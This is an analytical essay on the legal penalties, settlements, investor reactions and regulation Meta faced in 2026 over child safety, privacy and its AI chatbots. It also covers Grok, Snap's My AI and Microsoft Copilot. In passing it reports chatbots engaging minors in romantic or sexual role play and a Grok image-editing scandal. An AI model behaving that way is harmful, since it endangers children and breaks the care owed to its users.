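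Meta said in August that it would appeal. Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, expected the appeal to take "months, if not years", according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). The five-year period stops running during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. Meta's main argument, which it gave to Fox Business in *Meta vows appeal of 'landmark' social media verdicts*, is that Section 230 should have blocked such cases. Biedscheid ruled that the law does not protect a platform's own design, but he found no binding precedent on the point and no earlier New Mexico case in which a court had created a fund like this one, so the higher courts will have open questions to settle.

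In a separate Los Angeles case, a jury awarded one young woman $6 million against Meta and Google's YouTube. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said it would appeal too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

### The settlement with 47 states

On 26 August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled similar claims by 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years and continued to deny the allegations. The judge approved the deal within hours, as NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports.

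Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. They will also be able to choose a feed that an algorithm has not personalised. The main terms the states announced do not cover chatbots. An independent auditor will have wide access to information and may speak directly to the attorneys general. In New Mexico, by contrast, Biedscheid refused to appoint a monitor because he thought the state's proposal was too vague about what the monitor would measure.

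The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* reports that Meta must pay about $5.3 billion of the settlement only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and together pay the same amount. Without that money, Meta would pay about $1.2 billion a year. The table compares the awards with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion and profit of about $60 billion.

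| Payment | Share of a year's revenue | Share of a year's profit | Days of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico child-safety case, $942m in total | 0.5% | 1.6% | 2 |
| Settlement, per year, if rivals stay out: $1.2bn | 0.6% | 2% | 2 |
| Settlement, per year, at most: $1.7bn | 0.9% | 3% | 3 |
| New Mexico privacy case, $25bn | 12% | 42% | 45 |

Amanda Raffoul and colleagues estimated in 2023 that Instagram had earned about $4 billion in 2022 from ads shown to Americans aged 13 to 17. Meta's maximum payment under the settlement is more than 40% of that amount, though it is small compared with Meta's whole business. Florida's attorney general, who stayed out of the settlement, called the payments "peanuts", according to Common Dreams.

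The payments themselves give Meta little reason to make its products safer, because they would be the same even if its platforms harmed twice as many teenagers next year. The time limits, the auditor and the remaining lawsuits are more likely to change what Meta does, since they depend on its future conduct.

### Why the terms depend on rivals

Meta has some reason to fear acting alone, because a teenager who reaches Instagram's limit can probably switch to another app they already use. A 2024 Pew Research Center survey, which Biedscheid cites, found that 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily, compared with 57% for TikTok and 50% for Instagram.

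In a hypothetical example, a one-hour limit costs a platform $200 million a year in lost advertising but saves it $300 million a year in lawsuits. If only one of two platforms has the limit, it loses another $300 million of advertising to its rival.

| | Rival has no limit | Rival adopts the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Platform has no limit | $0 | +$300m |
| Platform adopts the limit | −$200m | +$100m |

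Each platform does better without the limit, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both adopted it. Under the settlement, Meta's two-hour limit falls to one hour only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar rules. Meta therefore no longer risks losing $200 million by adopting the stricter limit alone. A rival also can't gain $300 million by staying out while Meta tightens its limit, so it should join and gain $100 million rather than stay out and gain nothing.

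Under these clauses, Meta has to keep the two-hour limit whatever its competitors do, and their cooperation can only make the rules stricter. By contrast, the clauses in the frontier safety frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has none.

The payment condition may undermine the arrangement. If YouTube and TikTok split $5.3 billion equally over ten years, each would pay $265 million a year, turning the $100 million gain in the example into a loss of $165 million. Joining might still be worthwhile if it also ended the states' claims against them. Meta publicly urged both companies to join, although it would owe an extra $5.3 billion if they did. It may have agreed to that condition because it doubted that they ever would.

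### The $25 billion privacy penalty

By far the largest award against Meta came on 21 October 2026, when another New Mexico judge, Francis Mathew, ordered it to pay the state $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about their privacy and about how it moderated content. The suit, which did not concern AI, followed the revelation that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on as many as 87 million users. International Business Times' *Meta Hit With Record $25 Billion Penalty in New Mexico* reports that Meta will appeal and that the payment is on hold pending the appeal. Meta's lawyer argued that the jurors had not found that any New Mexican had seen the misleading statements or been harmed by them.

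The case shows how unpredictable Meta's legal exposure is. The jury found more than 43 million violations, which would have totaled more than $219 billion at $5,000 each, but Mathew reduced the sum. According to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico*, six other states settled similar claims for $459.2 million. That averages about $77 million per state, while New Mexico won more than 300 times as much.

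New Mexico's privacy penalty is also 67 times its jury penalty for child safety, mainly because the privacy jury counted millions of violations and the child safety jury counted 75,000 young people. Few people would say that the privacy offence was 67 times as harmful. Penalties have to be roughly proportional to harm if they are to lead a company to repair its most harmful products first. A company facing penalties like these learns instead to be careful about public statements, and perhaps to settle early.

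### Teenagers and Meta's AI characters

Meta has changed its rules on teenagers' conversations with its chatbots several times since early 2025. Its AI characters are chatbots with invented personalities, separate from its general assistant, Meta AI.

| Date | Change | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Meta blocks sexual role play with Meta AI on accounts registered to minors | *The Wall Street Journal* tells Meta what its test accounts found |
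| August 2025 | Meta deletes the rules that allowed romantic conversations with children, then bars its chatbots from discussing self-harm and other sensitive topics with teenagers | Questions and an article from Reuters; a senator's demand for documents |
| October 2025 | Meta previews parental controls for AI characters | The FTC's September demand for information about companion chatbots |
| 23 January 2026 | Meta announces that it will withdraw AI characters from teenagers worldwide | Preparations for the New Mexico trial, which began on 2 February |
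| July 2026 | Meta announces alerts to parents if a teenager's AI chats suggest a risk of suicide | The March verdicts and the second New Mexico trial in May |
| 6 August 2026 | Biedscheid bans romantic or sexualised chatbot conversations with minors in New Mexico | The two trials |
| October 2026 | Meta lets parents see the topics of their children's AI chats | The August judgment and settlement |

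Details of the later changes come from The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*, ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) and Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026). Hutchinson adds that parents cannot read the conversations themselves.

Outside pressure came before each of Meta's changes, but the timing is weak evidence that the pressure caused them. Between August 2025 and October 2026 Meta faced a leak, two federal inquiries, several trials and a very large settlement, so almost any announcement would have followed one of them. Engineers also need months to build features such as parental controls, and may have started before the event that seems to have prompted the work.

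Meta's changes of April and August 2025 are the easiest to attribute to outsiders, because the company changed the specific behaviour reporters had asked about soon after their enquiries. Its own safety staff had already objected to romantic chatbots in early 2024, so the main change was that people outside the company now knew about the problem too.

Meta's withdrawal of its AI characters from teenagers in January 2026 is harder to explain. The Hans India's *Meta Pauses AI Character Access for Teens Ahead of New Safety Update* notes that it came days before the New Mexico trial, but also gives Meta's own reason, that parents had asked for more insight and control. Both explanations could be true. Meta withdrew the characters worldwide, which is more than a court in New Mexico could have ordered. The start-up Character.AI had already stopped open-ended chats for under-18s, so Meta was not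 the only firm under pressure.

Meta had already changed its rules on romantic chats and announced that it would withdraw the characters before Biedscheid's ban, so the ban probably changed little in the product immediately. It is still useful because, if it survives the appeal, it bars Meta from restoring such conversations in New Mexico for five years.

### What investors do

Investors could punish careless firms more quickly than courts could. Researchers usually measure investors' reactions with an event study. They estimate the return they would expect from how a company's shares normally move with the market, subtract it from the actual return around the date of the bad news, and average the difference over many events.

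In 2021 the economist René Stulz and four colleagues published an event study of nearly 200 successful cyberattacks on American companies. When attackers took customers' financial information, the companies' shares lost about 1% on average over three days. Other attacks had little effect. This fits the idea that investors respond to harms that lose the company customers or money. No comparably solid estimate exists for AI incidents, which are fewer and often have no clear date. If a share typically moves by 2% a day for unrelated reasons, a study of one-day reactions needs about 30 incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of 1%.

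Single cases are much less reliable evidence. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February 2023, after Reuters found a factual error in an advertisement for its chatbot Bard. But Microsoft had presented its new Bing the day before, and Google's event on the 8th disappointed investors. They may have worried less about false answers than about Google falling behind, in which case they were rewarding firms for moving quickly.

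Fines seem to matter even less to investors. In July 2019 Facebook's shares rose by almost 2% on the day of the first reports that the FTC would fine it $5 billion, because investors had expected a fine and were probably relieved to know its size. After Biedscheid's ruling, Meta's shares opened about half a percent lower and regained most of that during the day, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). The $942 million is less than 0.1% of Meta's market value, so its effect would be too small to distinguish from ordinary price movements. An analyst cited in Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026) expected even the $25 billion penalty to have little effect on a company worth nearly $2 trillion.

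### Whether advertisers and business customers leave

More than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook in July 2020 to protest against hate speech on the platform. Facebook's revenue still grew by 22% that quarter, because most of its income came from millions of smaller advertisers. Large brands did much more damage to Twitter, now X, which depended more on them. Elon Musk said in July 2023 that Twitter's advertising revenue had fallen by about half since he bought the company. Large brands care about what appears next to their ads and can easily advertise elsewhere. Neither case involved a chatbot, but they suggest that a boycott works only against a company with a few large advertisers.

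Business customers have a more direct influence on AI products. In March 2024 the US House of Representatives banned its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot because it might send House data to unapproved cloud services. Microsoft was preparing a government version with stricter security, and in September 2025 the House announced that it would give Copilot to thousands of staff. Microsoft had probably planned that version anyway. Still, the House knew what it needed and withheld its business until it was satisfied, which a teenager using a free chatbot can hardly do.

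### Enforcement in Britain and the European Union

European regulators have mostly acted against platforms' AI through privacy law, which was already in force when chatbots launched. In August 2024 Ireland's data-protection regulator took X to court for using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed within days to suspend the practice and later made the commitment permanent for the posts in dispute. The case was quick because the regulator could ask a judge for an immediate halt instead of waiting years to impose a fine. The case protected people's data but did not make Grok's answers safer.

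Safety law has been slower. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026, after Grok's image editing caused a scandal, and the European Commission followed two weeks later. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. X announced tighter limits on 14 January, but other governments had also threatened or blocked Grok by then, so the change cannot be attributed to Ofcom alone.

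In October 2023, Britain's data-protection regulator issued a preliminary notice stating that Snap might not have properly assessed the risks its chatbot, My AI, posed to users' privacy, particularly children's. The regulator closed the case without a fine in May 2024, after Snap carried out a more thorough assessment and showed that it had put safeguards in place.

### Paperwork and withdrawal

Critics of penalties could cite the Snap case, in which the regulator objected to a document and the company wrote a better one. In one test, Snap's My AI was among the few assistants that mostly refused to help supposed 13-year-olds plan violence, but that test came about two years later and did not measure privacy.

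Much of Biedscheid's order also requires Meta to give users information. Meta must show a banner with links to its safety pages to adults once a month and to teenagers once a week, and show new teenage users a safety screen every day for a month. A company can comply fully with such an order even if teenagers dismiss every banner. Biedscheid chose these measures partly because the law kept him from ordering changes to the feed. For age checks, he largely adopted Meta's own proposal and called the result "far from ideal or sufficient".

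The order sets one target for results, but it is easy to meet. Meta must improve its rate of detecting new images of child sexual abuse by at least 5% over the period. If it now finds 40 of every 100 such images, finding 42 would be enough.

A company may also withdraw from a state that penalizes it. Before the second New Mexico trial, Meta warned that it might have to remove its platforms from the state entirely, which Torrez dismissed as a "PR stunt", according to Fortune (2026). A small state can impose penalties larger than its whole value to the company, which makes leaving a real option, although it would not cancel what Meta already owes. If Meta earns roughly $200 a year from each of New Mexico's 2.1 million people, which is a guess, its revenue there is about $420 million. The $942 million would then be more than two years of that revenue, and the $25 billion about 60 years.

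Withdrawal sometimes protects people. Blocking teenagers' access to AI characters, for example, prevents sexual conversations between them. But teenagers also lose whatever was useful, and some will move to a less careful app. Europeans experienced a milder form of withdrawal when Meta postponed its assistant in the European Union in June 2024, after the Irish regulator objected to its plans to train AI on users' posts. Mainly because of this dispute, Meta did not launch the assistant there until March 2025, and it had fewer features.

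Penalties have worked better when they were tied to a specific repair and a date. Taiwan's threat of a fine for each scam ad from an unverified advertiser made Meta verify advertisers quickly. Biedscheid's order that a person must look at certain reports of child abuse before Meta forwards them is similarly concrete, because police officers, who had complained that most of Meta's reports were useless, will notice if that continues. For chatbots, the equivalent would be regular tests with accounts registered to teenagers and a fine for each failure above a set rate. Fortune (2026) reports that Torrez is working with lawmakers on bills that would cover AI and chatbots. The bills could require such tests of every company at once, which Biedscheid could not do.
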